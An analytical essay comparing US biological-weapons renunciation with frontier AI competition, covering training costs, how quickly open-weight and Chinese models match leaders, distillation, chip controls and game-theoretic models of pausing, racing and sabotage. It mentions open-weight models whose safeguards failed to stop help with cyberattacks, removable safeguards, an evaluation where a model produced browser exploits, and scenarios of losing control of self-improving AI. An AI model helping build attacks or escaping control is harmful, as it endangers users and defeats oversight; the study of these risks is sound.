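If biological weapons stayed rare because they were not very useful, a technical advance that made them more useful could cause them to spread. Cross and Carus compared the record of past programmes with theories of arms races in a 2025 study and concluded that a biological arms race is highly unlikely.

Cross and Carus argue that arms races have involved weapons that rivals can see and count, such as battleships and missiles. Biological programmes are secret, bring no prestige and offer no clear measure of who is ahead. A state might still arm out of fear of what others could be hiding. Russia has spent a decade accusing the United States and others of running secret programmes, but Cross and Carus found no evidence that any country responded by starting one. They also reject the assumption that a government will build a weapon because technology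 makes it easier, though they expect some states to keep using toxins for assassination and perhaps germs for sabotage. They considered AI's effect on the danger from less skilled people still untested in 2025.

Yelena Biberman, a political scientist at Skidmore College, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*. She argues that gene editing and machine learning are removing the drawbacks that made biological weapons impractical. Engineered weapons could take countless forms, might escape detection and might be impossible to trace to an attacker, so the threat of retaliation would not deter their use. She wants a formal verification system. Analysts also disagree about the effect of COVID-19. Cross and Carus think that a pandemic nobody could control made governments less interested in contagious weapons, whereas *Guarding Against Catastrophic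 Biological Risks* raises the concern that the damage made such weapons more attractive.

Cross and Carus have the better historical evidence, but they are more confident than it allows. They say that the number of states pursuing biological weapons is at an all-time low, but also that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect small covert programmes. The long record of useless weapons is also a weak guide to the future if the weapons change. Biberman shows that engineered weapons would be hard to deter but gives no example of a state that has decided to build one. The evidence so far fits Cross and Carus better, but that would change if a government came to believe it could aim a disease precisely.

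### Success with a cheating rival

Whether the 1969 decision succeeded depends on what it was meant to achieve. It did not stop the Soviet Union, the main US rival, from building the largest biological weapons arsenal in history.

If the decision was meant to stop the Soviet Union from making biological weapons, it failed. It probably did not cause the Soviet programme, which was already decades old and had continued while the United States was making germ weapons. It may have made expanding the programme more attractive by removing a competitor, but the evidence on Soviet motives is too thin to tell.

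If the purpose was to give up something of little value at little risk, the decision succeeded. The United States lost its hedge against a rival's secret programme, and the Soviet Union had one whose scale American intelligence had missed. But the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons against the United States or its allies. The threat of nuclear retaliation gave it a strong reason not to, whether or not Pine Bluff was still making bacteria. The success was partly luck, because in a war the United States might have regretted having only conventional and nuclear replies, as General Wheeler had warned.

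The claim that the decision kept biological weapons from spreading remains unproven, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the United States had continued its programme. But the Soviet programme allows a partial test of Meselson's reasoning. The Soviet Union did much technical work after 1972, yet no third state is known to have become able to spread agents on a large scale, so techniques seem to have leaked less than he feared.

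The test covers only part of his argument. Because the Soviet programme was secret, it could not show other governments that the weapon worked or make owning one respectable. An American programme that continued in the open, with published manuals and a defence budget that Congress debated every year, would have done both. If the renunciation limited the spread of biological weapons, it probably did so more by withholding the strongest state's approval than by keeping techniques scarce.

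## How quickly and cheaply can others match frontier AI?

Several research groups and government institutes track the cost of AI from year to year, which nobody seems to have done for biological weapons in the 1960s. They measure three costs: what a company spends to reach an ability first, what a rival spends to match it some months later, and what anyone spends to run a finished model. The cost of getting there first rises every year, while the cost of running a model of any given ability falls sharply.

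### The cost of being first

A company trains a language model by passing huge amounts of text through thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the model's internal numbers, or weights, until it predicts the text well. *Trends in AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power, or compute, used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost has grown more slowly, by 3.5 times a year, because a dollar spent on chips buys about 49 per cent more performance each year.

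Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch's data, puts the most expensive single training run up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. That doesn't fit well with the estimate that costs grow 3.5 times a year, which would mean about a sixtyfold increase since GPT-4. Companies disclose little about their newest models, so the chart may miss the most expensive runs.

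The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models, so the company that goes first also pays for ideas that fail.

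Total spending has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI. These totals presumably include the cost of running models for customers and so overstate the cost of developing new ones.

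### The cost of matching

A rival that learns which ideas worked can skip many of the failures. Denain and Wu tested this with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their finances when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. In a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai spent $216 million.

If followers save on experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their budgets than of OpenAI's. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, close to OpenAI's 9.6 per cent. It was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, but about 12 per cent without its Hailuo video models. Followers evidently still run a lot of experiments, although they spend far less in total.

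Epoch AI combines scores from many standard tests into a single index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0 on it. Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later by the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 148.2, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took about 66 trillion trillion arithmetic operations, a figure it labels speculative, and that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 trillion trillion, about one-eleventh as many.

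Denain and Wu's formula turns operations into dollars:

**cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

The final training run for Kimi K2.5 cost between $7 million and $33 million, assuming a chip that peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second, achieves 15 to 35 per cent of that in ordinary training, and rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. If such runs take up between an eighth and a quarter of research compute, as they did at Z.ai and MiniMax, all the research compute would cost four to eight times as much. This rough calculation leaves out salaries, but it suggests that a company could match a leading model on benchmarks within six months for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, when the leaders were spending billions.

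### The cost of running a model

A model's owner can sell access to it or publish its weights. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model* and run or alter it on suitable computers. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and customers send it questions over the internet. Either way, users pay by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared current and past prices for running benchmarks and found that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost $10 to $20 in a year and $1 to $4 in two years. The best available performance does not get cheaper in the same way, because much of the recent progress on hard tests has come from models that cost more to run.

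Prices also depend on competition. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 per cent. An analyst quoted in the article thought average prices were falling partly because companies had to cut them and partly because customers were moving to simpler models. A sudden price cut may therefore reflect a smaller profit margin rather than cheaper technology.

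Open-weight models from developers behind the frontier can be very cheap to run. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, compared several on simulated cyberattacks that use 100 million tokens. Each run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

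Chinese models' price advantage shrinks when they are compared with smaller American models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar ability. Depending on the benchmark, DeepSeek's model cost from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. Part of the apparent price gap between Chinese and American models therefore comes from comparing newer, more efficient models with older, larger ones.

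Low running costs put some dangerous abilities within reach of small groups. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 Epoch researchers used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox web browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model built the attacks from security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users.

### Measuring the lag

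The lag is the time between a leading model first reaching some level of ability and a follower reaching it. Estimates for 2026 vary from about two to eight months, mostly because researchers use different tests and different rules for what counts as a match.

Epoch found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked back for the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. This rule was generous, because it counted a match if the open model came out ahead in just 5 per cent of simulated repeats of the scoring. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

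The difference in scores supports the longer estimate. The open models were on average 8 points behind on an index whose leading score rises by about 14 points a year, a gap equal to almost seven months of progress.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and measured each model's lag on the day it came out. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no open-weight model had improved on Kimi's score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out. Measuring on release day makes followers look closer than they are on average, because each release briefly narrows the gap.

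The choice of tests matters even more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI fixed its tests before seeing any results, included some the public had never seen, and found a lag of about eight months. DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent on a contest-mathematics benchmark, against 100 for GPT-5.5, but 44 per cent against 78 on a private test of translating software between programming languages.

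Developers can tune a model for public test questions, so private tests are probably a better guide to general ability. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but others have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

Measuring the gap is also difficult because models are released at intervals and seldom have exactly equal scores. Researchers can match a follower to the nearest leading model above or below it, or fit a smooth trend to each group and compare the trends. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers trend lines because the other two methods overstate or understate the gap.

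Some reports give the gap in test scores instead of months. Caixin Global (2026), for instance, reported that Stanford University's AI Index found the top American and Chinese models only 2.7 per cent apart. This figure cannot show how long closing the gap would take, because the last few points on a test may be the hardest to gain.

Chinese models and open-weight models are also different groups, although they overlap heavily. Some Chinese models are closed, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo is American. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models, both open and closed, had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

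A model can be close to the frontier in one field and far behind in another. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models on Arena's tests of building web pages. A week later, a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well behind in hacking. On 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it never took full control of the program, while the strongest American models did so on about 20. It did complete one simulated attack on a company network in ten attempts.

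All these figures measure how far followers lag behind models that the public can use. Leading companies sometimes hold back their best models, so followers may be further behind the true frontier than any of the figures show.

### From Claude Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which was then among the best models at hacking. The UK institute tested it on 70 short tasks, ranging from some that need only a little technical background to others that need ten years' experience. In April DeepSeek released V4 Pro, which did about as well as Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.5. On 16 June, 131 days after the release of Opus 4.6, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, the first open-weight model to match Opus 4.6 in the institute's tests. It did so at every level of difficulty.

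GLM-5.2 was also cheaper, at $6.12 a task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6 on tasks that both models always solved. CAISI (2026) likewise judged the two similar at hacking, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks. Stronger safeguards would have given little protection, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove them.

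The same model's lag differed on other tests. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used a public index to calculate the shortest lag.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Release date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public index of general ability | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 103 days |
| UK institute's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 131 days |
| CAISI's tests of general ability | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 187 days |
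| UK institute's long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 204 days |

The long simulated attacks were the hardest to match. One involves 32 steps through a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The institute could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. It considers this result weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has fewer long simulations.

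By June the leading models had also improved. In April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen, and GLM-5.2 did not match them.

The institute concluded that the lag in hacking had shrunk to four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch estimated a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. The two groups use different tests, so these figures do not show that the lag has grown again, but they give little reason to expect it to keep shrinking.

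### How a capability spreads

Some of a follower's progress would have happened without the leader's work. The rest, called *spillover*, happens only because the leader did the work first, so it is the only part that could disappear if the leader held back.

Companies and universities publish many of their techniques, and a new product shows rivals what is possible even when its maker doesn't explain how it works. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies built similar models within months. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A follower that knows the method still needs perhaps three months to train a model, while the leader continues to improve.

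Hiring researchers from leading companies can help others catch up, because the researchers bring tacit knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. People have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral in France. But researchers also move to the leading companies, which can pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

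In distillation, a company trains its own model to imitate a stronger one's answers to a large number of questions, often including the reasoning behind them. About 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on much of the ability of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, and Epoch thinks those exchanges may have yielded 100 billion tokens.

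Distillation works less well as the receiving model gets smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model of similar size scored 62.1 per cent, and one about a twentieth of the size scored 33.8 per cent. Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks they were trained for and worse elsewhere. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually needs to learn from its own trial and error, which takes more compute. Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company reach a given ability with several times less compute, but not ten times less.

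A model's weights are computer files, so a thief who copies them gets all of the model's abilities at once without paying to train it. Copying a biological weapon was never this easy, as the slow work at Stepnogorsk showed. None of the estimates of lag would include a thief who kept the theft secret.

When a company publishes a model's weights, everyone else catches up to that model immediately, and the company cannot undo the release. Most recent open releases have come from companies behind the frontier. After DeepSeek published R1, the Chinese company Baidu dropped its policy of keeping its models closed. Meta, once the best-known American supporter of open release, has been moving toward closed models.

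Companies behind the frontier also develop new methods. DeepSeek, for example, developed techniques for using memory more efficiently and for training models to reason, which richer companies can copy. Still, Epoch notes that many of the biggest advances came from OpenAI and Google, and it doubts that companies with less compute will find new methods faster than those with more.

Distillation from a leader's model and theft of its weights are pure spillover. Published methods and hiring are spillover when the paper or the person comes from the leader, and independent work is not spillover. Open release by a follower is a mixture. For example, someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets Z.ai's own inventions and anything Z.ai learned from American companies, and nobody outside Z.ai can separate the two. Denain and Wu mention that an earlier Z.ai model often called itself Claude, but the model might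 have learned that from AI-written text on the web.

### Why chips slow it down

Knowing how to build a frontier model is of limited use without the chips to test ideas, train the model and serve customers. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch thinks copying and distillation reduce the disadvantage of having less compute but don't remove it, because the leading companies can use most of the same methods.

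Epoch estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing faster, at fivefold a year, so a company whose supply grew only as fast as the world's would fall further behind the leaders. A one-gigawatt data centre also takes about two years to build.

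Money also limits followers. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

American export rules also stop Chinese companies from buying the best Nvidia chips, and China's own chip industry is behind. Many have rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad instead. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

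The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months. These are forecasts, and a company that wants the rules relaxed has reason to stress the harm. But the 64-day lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro dates from before the new rule, so it may be a poor guide to 2027. Even before the rule, Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, had said the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

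Chinese companies might still smuggle chips or find other places to rent them, and Chinese factories will probably improve. Epoch expects the gap to persist for two or three years and is unsure what happens after that.

A chip shortage does much less to stop people from using a model someone else has trained. It limits how many copies they can run, which matters to a government that wants millions of AI agents working at once but hardly matters to a small group that downloads GLM-5.2 and pays $46 for a single simulated attack.

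## When would it pay a leading state to hold back frontier AI?

Followers can match the leading AI models on many tests within months and at far lower cost, so a state at the frontier pays to develop abilities that its rivals soon have too. Meselson had a similar worry about biological weapons.

A government that gave up biological weapons could hope that other states would never acquire them. But rivals will probably reach today's AI abilities whatever the leader does, so restraint mostly affects when they get there. The leader has to weigh losing months of its lead against giving everyone more months to prepare.

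A leading state can hold back to different degrees. It could make its companies stop training stronger models, or it could let them train in private and delay release. Delaying release would be enough to keep rivals from distilling the new models, because a rival can distil only from a model it can query.

### The case for pressing on

Even a short lead could be decisive if AI takes over AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. If that made the whole field only ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Rivals would speed up too when they reached the same point, but by then the leader might be able to track enemy submarines or stop nuclear missiles.

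Strategists call such a position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that a state could get what it wants from every other state and keep that power indefinitely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it is far from clear that AI could provide one, because the leader would have to reduce the damage from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept. A RAND analysis describes the underlying disagreement about whether a lead would last. Some economists expect rivals to invest and imitate until an early lead disappears, as they did with earlier technologies. Others think general AI might let a leader stay ahead permanently.

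An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that leads erode and predicts "only minimal rewards for temporarily gaining the lead". Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. That is good evidence that leads end, but weaker evidence that nothing decisive can happen during one. Four years would also be a very long lead in AI.

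Another reason to press on is that rivals may not wait. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. If Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, American restraint would only change who leads.

The strongest models can also help defenders. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, reports that with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's government would have had the first chance to use it for hacking. But a head start in finding flaws helps defenders only if they can fix them. Hendrycks and colleagues note that browsers receive frequent updates, while power and water systems may run for years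 on old software.

Anthropic also argues that a large lead makes caution easier, because companies and governments in a close race feel pressure to skip safety measures. It thinks that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its argument also gives some support to slowing down, since Anthropic blames distillation for much of China's ability to keep up. If that is right, Chinese companies would have less to copy when American ones slowed down.

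### The case for holding back

The leader's spending can end up helping criminals as well as rival governments, because anyone can download a follower's open-weight model. The leader has an ability to itself for a few months, but the consequences of everyone having it last much longer.

A delay would give defenders time. Software companies could fix flaws before attackers had tools to find them, although three months would help a browser maker more than a water company. It would also leave more time to learn how to control stronger systems. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, to put off superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. (Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly every mental task.)

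Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state that let AI develop its own successors at full speed would probably lose control of them. Losing control would harm the leading state even if no rival ever copied its work.

Restraint also need not sacrifice much of a state's lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes the US has about ten times China's computing power, and estimates that the safety rules people are asking for would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes 23 measures to prepare for the risks of AI doing AI research. One of its criteria is that the measures should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. These proposals avoid most of the competitive disadvantage of a pause, but would gain much less time.

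### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each month of lead is worth 1 to the leading state and that its rivals are six months behind. Once a new ability spreads, it will do harm worth 20, for instance through cyberattacks. If the leader delays by three months, defenders use the time to cut this harm by a quarter, a gain of 5.

If rivals advance independently, the delay shortens the leader's lead by three months, a loss of 3. Suppose it also creates a 10 per cent chance that a rival overtakes the leader, with a loss of 30. That adds an expected loss of 3. The total expected loss is 6 and the gain is 5, so the leader is better off not delaying.

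If rivals advance only by copying, they have nothing new to copy for three months, so the gap stays at six months. The leading state loses almost nothing by delaying and gains 5, so the delay is worthwhile.

With a two-month lead and independent rivals, a three-month delay is a mistake. The leader ends up a month behind. It loses a lead worth 2, and the loss of 30 becomes close to certain, so it loses about 32 to gain 5.

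The result for the six-month lead is close. If the chance that a rival takes over were 5 per cent instead of 10, the delay would cost 4.5 and be worthwhile. But the example overstates the benefit of delay when rivals are independent. They reach the dangerous ability on their own schedule, so the leader's pause does not postpone the harm or give defenders more time.

A better version makes both the gain and the loss depend on spillover. If spillover accounts for a quarter of rivals' progress, a three-month delay slows them by about three weeks. The gain is then a quarter of 5, or 1.25, and the loss is three-quarters of 6, or 4.5.

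| Spillover as a share of rivals' progress | Harm avoided | Cost of the delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 4.5 | −3.25 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 75% | 3.75 | 1.5 | +2.25 |
| 100% | 5 | 0 | +5 |

The delay is worthwhile when spillover exceeds about 55 per cent. If the harm were 40 instead of 20, that threshold would fall to about 38 per cent. Spillover matters whatever the numbers, because it determines both how much of its lead the leading state gives up and how much time defenders gain.

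A leading state might get some of the benefit of holding back by training the model and letting defenders use it before anyone else. Defenders would get a head start and the state would keep its lead, provided that nobody stole the model.

### How much do rivals depend on the leader?

Nobody has measured well how much American AI progress spills over to other countries. *America First*, a newsletter essay, points out a tension between American companies' complaints that Chinese companies copy them and their warnings that China would overtake them if they slowed down. If Chinese progress follows American progress, the United States might be able to slow the whole field without a treaty. The writer admits that the evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets" and asks for a measure of how much each foreign model draws on public American ones.

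AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal.

The measured lags cannot show how much followers depend on the leader's work. A company that stays six months behind might be copying everything, or it might be doing all its own research at the leader's speed, and the two cases would look different only if the leader stopped.

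Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models what would happen then. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that a follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a steady amount each month, and copying closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. If copying closes a tenth of the gap each month, it brings 10 points when the gap is 100 but only 2 when the gap is 20. A follower therefore slows down as it approaches a leader that has stopped. In the simplest version, the time it needs to catch up is:

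**catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ d**

Here *d* is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month, and *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. With *d* at 0.132 and *u* at 3.9, a follower that was six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. A follower that did no copying would need six. A leader can therefore pause for longer than its measured lead suggests, but only if its rivals rely heavily on copying it.

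In a fuller version with accelerating progress, Gan calculates that copying supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Gan derived this figure from the AI Futures Project's judgement that the lead is four to eight months and catching up would take 12 months. In the simple version, the same catch-up time requires copying to supply 94 per cent for a four-month lead, 80 per cent for a six-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead. All three are above the break-even point in the table, so anyone who accepts the 12-month judgement should also accept that a short delay would be worthwhile on the example's numbers. Someone who thinks a six-month lead allows a pause of only six or seven months should not accept that conclusion.

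Gan also considers a leader that slows down without stopping. It stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. With Gan's numbers, that research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed, so the leader could stay ahead by using less than 1 per cent of its computing power to make models more capable. If it used only half a per cent, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. Even a leader that stays ahead loses some of its lead by slowing down, which leaves it less time to react if something goes wrong.

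The model also gives the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI, before one country builds AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Gan started from the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure of 75 per cent for a single country at full speed. The figures in the right-hand column do not assume that the danger ends when the first country builds such AI.

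| What the leader does while the follower races | Catastrophe, if danger ends with the first arrival | Catastrophe, if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Limits the estimated risk each month | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

A pause by the leader looks very good in the middle column and nearly useless in the right-hand column, so its benefit depends on whether a leader that finishes first could somehow make the follower safe. Gan calls this a substantive assumption, not a result of the model.

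The last two policies are versions of proposals by the AI Futures Project. Ideally, the project would have outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government set a limit. As an illustration, it supposes that this could cut the risk from 75 per cent to about 40 while the United States stayed ahead. In Gan's model, such limits slow the leader most at the end, when AI models are most dangerous, which lets a reckless follower catch up then. The chance of catastrophe is then higher than if the leader had not slowed down.

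### Caution in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

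A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so when *e* is 1 it considers that success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also raises the chance of disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* teams. The two effects balance when:

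**s = μ ÷ (e × n)**

The race settles there because no team gains by changing its own safety level. If *μ* is at least as large as *e* × *n*, every team chooses full safety. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader only has to be fast enough that competing isn't worthwhile for the second team. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. When *μ* is 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

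| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does more information about the teams' capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. When capabilities are public, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.3 if enmity is 1, but 0.6 if enmity is 0.5. This supports the argument that a large lead allows caution, and shows that less hostility between rivals would also allow it.

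Armstrong and colleagues assume one race with one winner, and teams that do not learn from each other. Their model therefore cannot show whether a temporary lead is worth having. If winning brought only a six-month advantage, a rival's win would hurt less, which is like lowering enmity and would make the race safer. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that an unsafe AI might not work well in practice, so teams might have to be careful to win. That seems right for everyday faults that customers notice, but less so for rare disasters.

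*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) presents a later model with one frontrunner and one rival, and derives conditions under which the frontrunner would choose to pause. These conditions depend on the frontrunner's chance of losing, how much it improves its odds of winning by racing while the rival pauses, and how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose that racing brings a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a side doubles its odds of winning by racing while the other pauses.

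If the rival also pauses, a frontrunner with a 40 per cent chance of losing will pause only if a catastrophe would do at least 1 unit of harm beyond the lost prize. One with a 20 per cent chance of losing will pause even if a catastrophe would do no further harm. If the rival keeps racing, the harm must be at least 2.6 units for the first frontrunner and 0.8 for the second. A secure leader therefore has more reason to pause than a threatened one, and may pause alone if it fears catastrophe enough. A rival that depends on spillover from the leader's work would improve its odds less by racing alone, so the leader could pause more readily.

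### Holding back together

If both leading states paused, neither would have to fear falling behind the other. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues for a Cold War-style détente between the United States and China, based on AI arms control, but sees little sign of one. After more than 1,100 AI company employees petitioned the US government in July 2026 to help pace the industry, Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) suggested that the more interesting question might be whether Beijing would listen.

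Gan examines when an agreement to pause could hold. In an illustrative version of Gan's game, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances secretly and the other does not respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had paused.

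Monitoring changes this because a country that discovers cheating can start racing again, which cuts the cheat's payoff to 1.0. On these numbers, a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating not worth it. But a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68 per cent chance of success. A government that wanted to prevent cheating, and not just make it unattractive on average, would want a much higher chance of discovery.

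The agreement also gets harder to maintain because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that broke the agreement later would catch up faster. In Gan's scenario, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors would have to find cheating sooner, which costs more, and after about 19 months the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last nearly 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible. The payoffs are invented, so the dates mean little, but the mechanism is still a problem for the AI Futures Project's plan, which includes a five-year pause.

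Secrecy inside companies makes an agreement to slow down harder to keep. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that see their rivals' new abilities only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rivals respond, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. Delaying release therefore reduces what rivals can copy but also makes it harder for them to trust that the leader has stopped.

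### Restraint under threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues do not think states will pause voluntarily, because armed forces want the dangerous abilities that would trigger a pause. Without a way to check compliance, each side would also suspect the other and continue in secret. They also reject a crash programme to give the United States a monopoly on superintelligence, because China would see the site by satellite and respond before the work was finished.

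*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts a standoff that it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build an AI that could dominate the others, its rivals' survival is threatened whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it, so they will sabotage the project. They might begin by stealing information and secretly corrupting a training run, then attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. No state would make the attempt, because each would expect this response.

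Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume that sabotage is easy and protection is hard. They estimate that a large underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders. They also assume that states can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial work. To make this easier, they suggest inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules.

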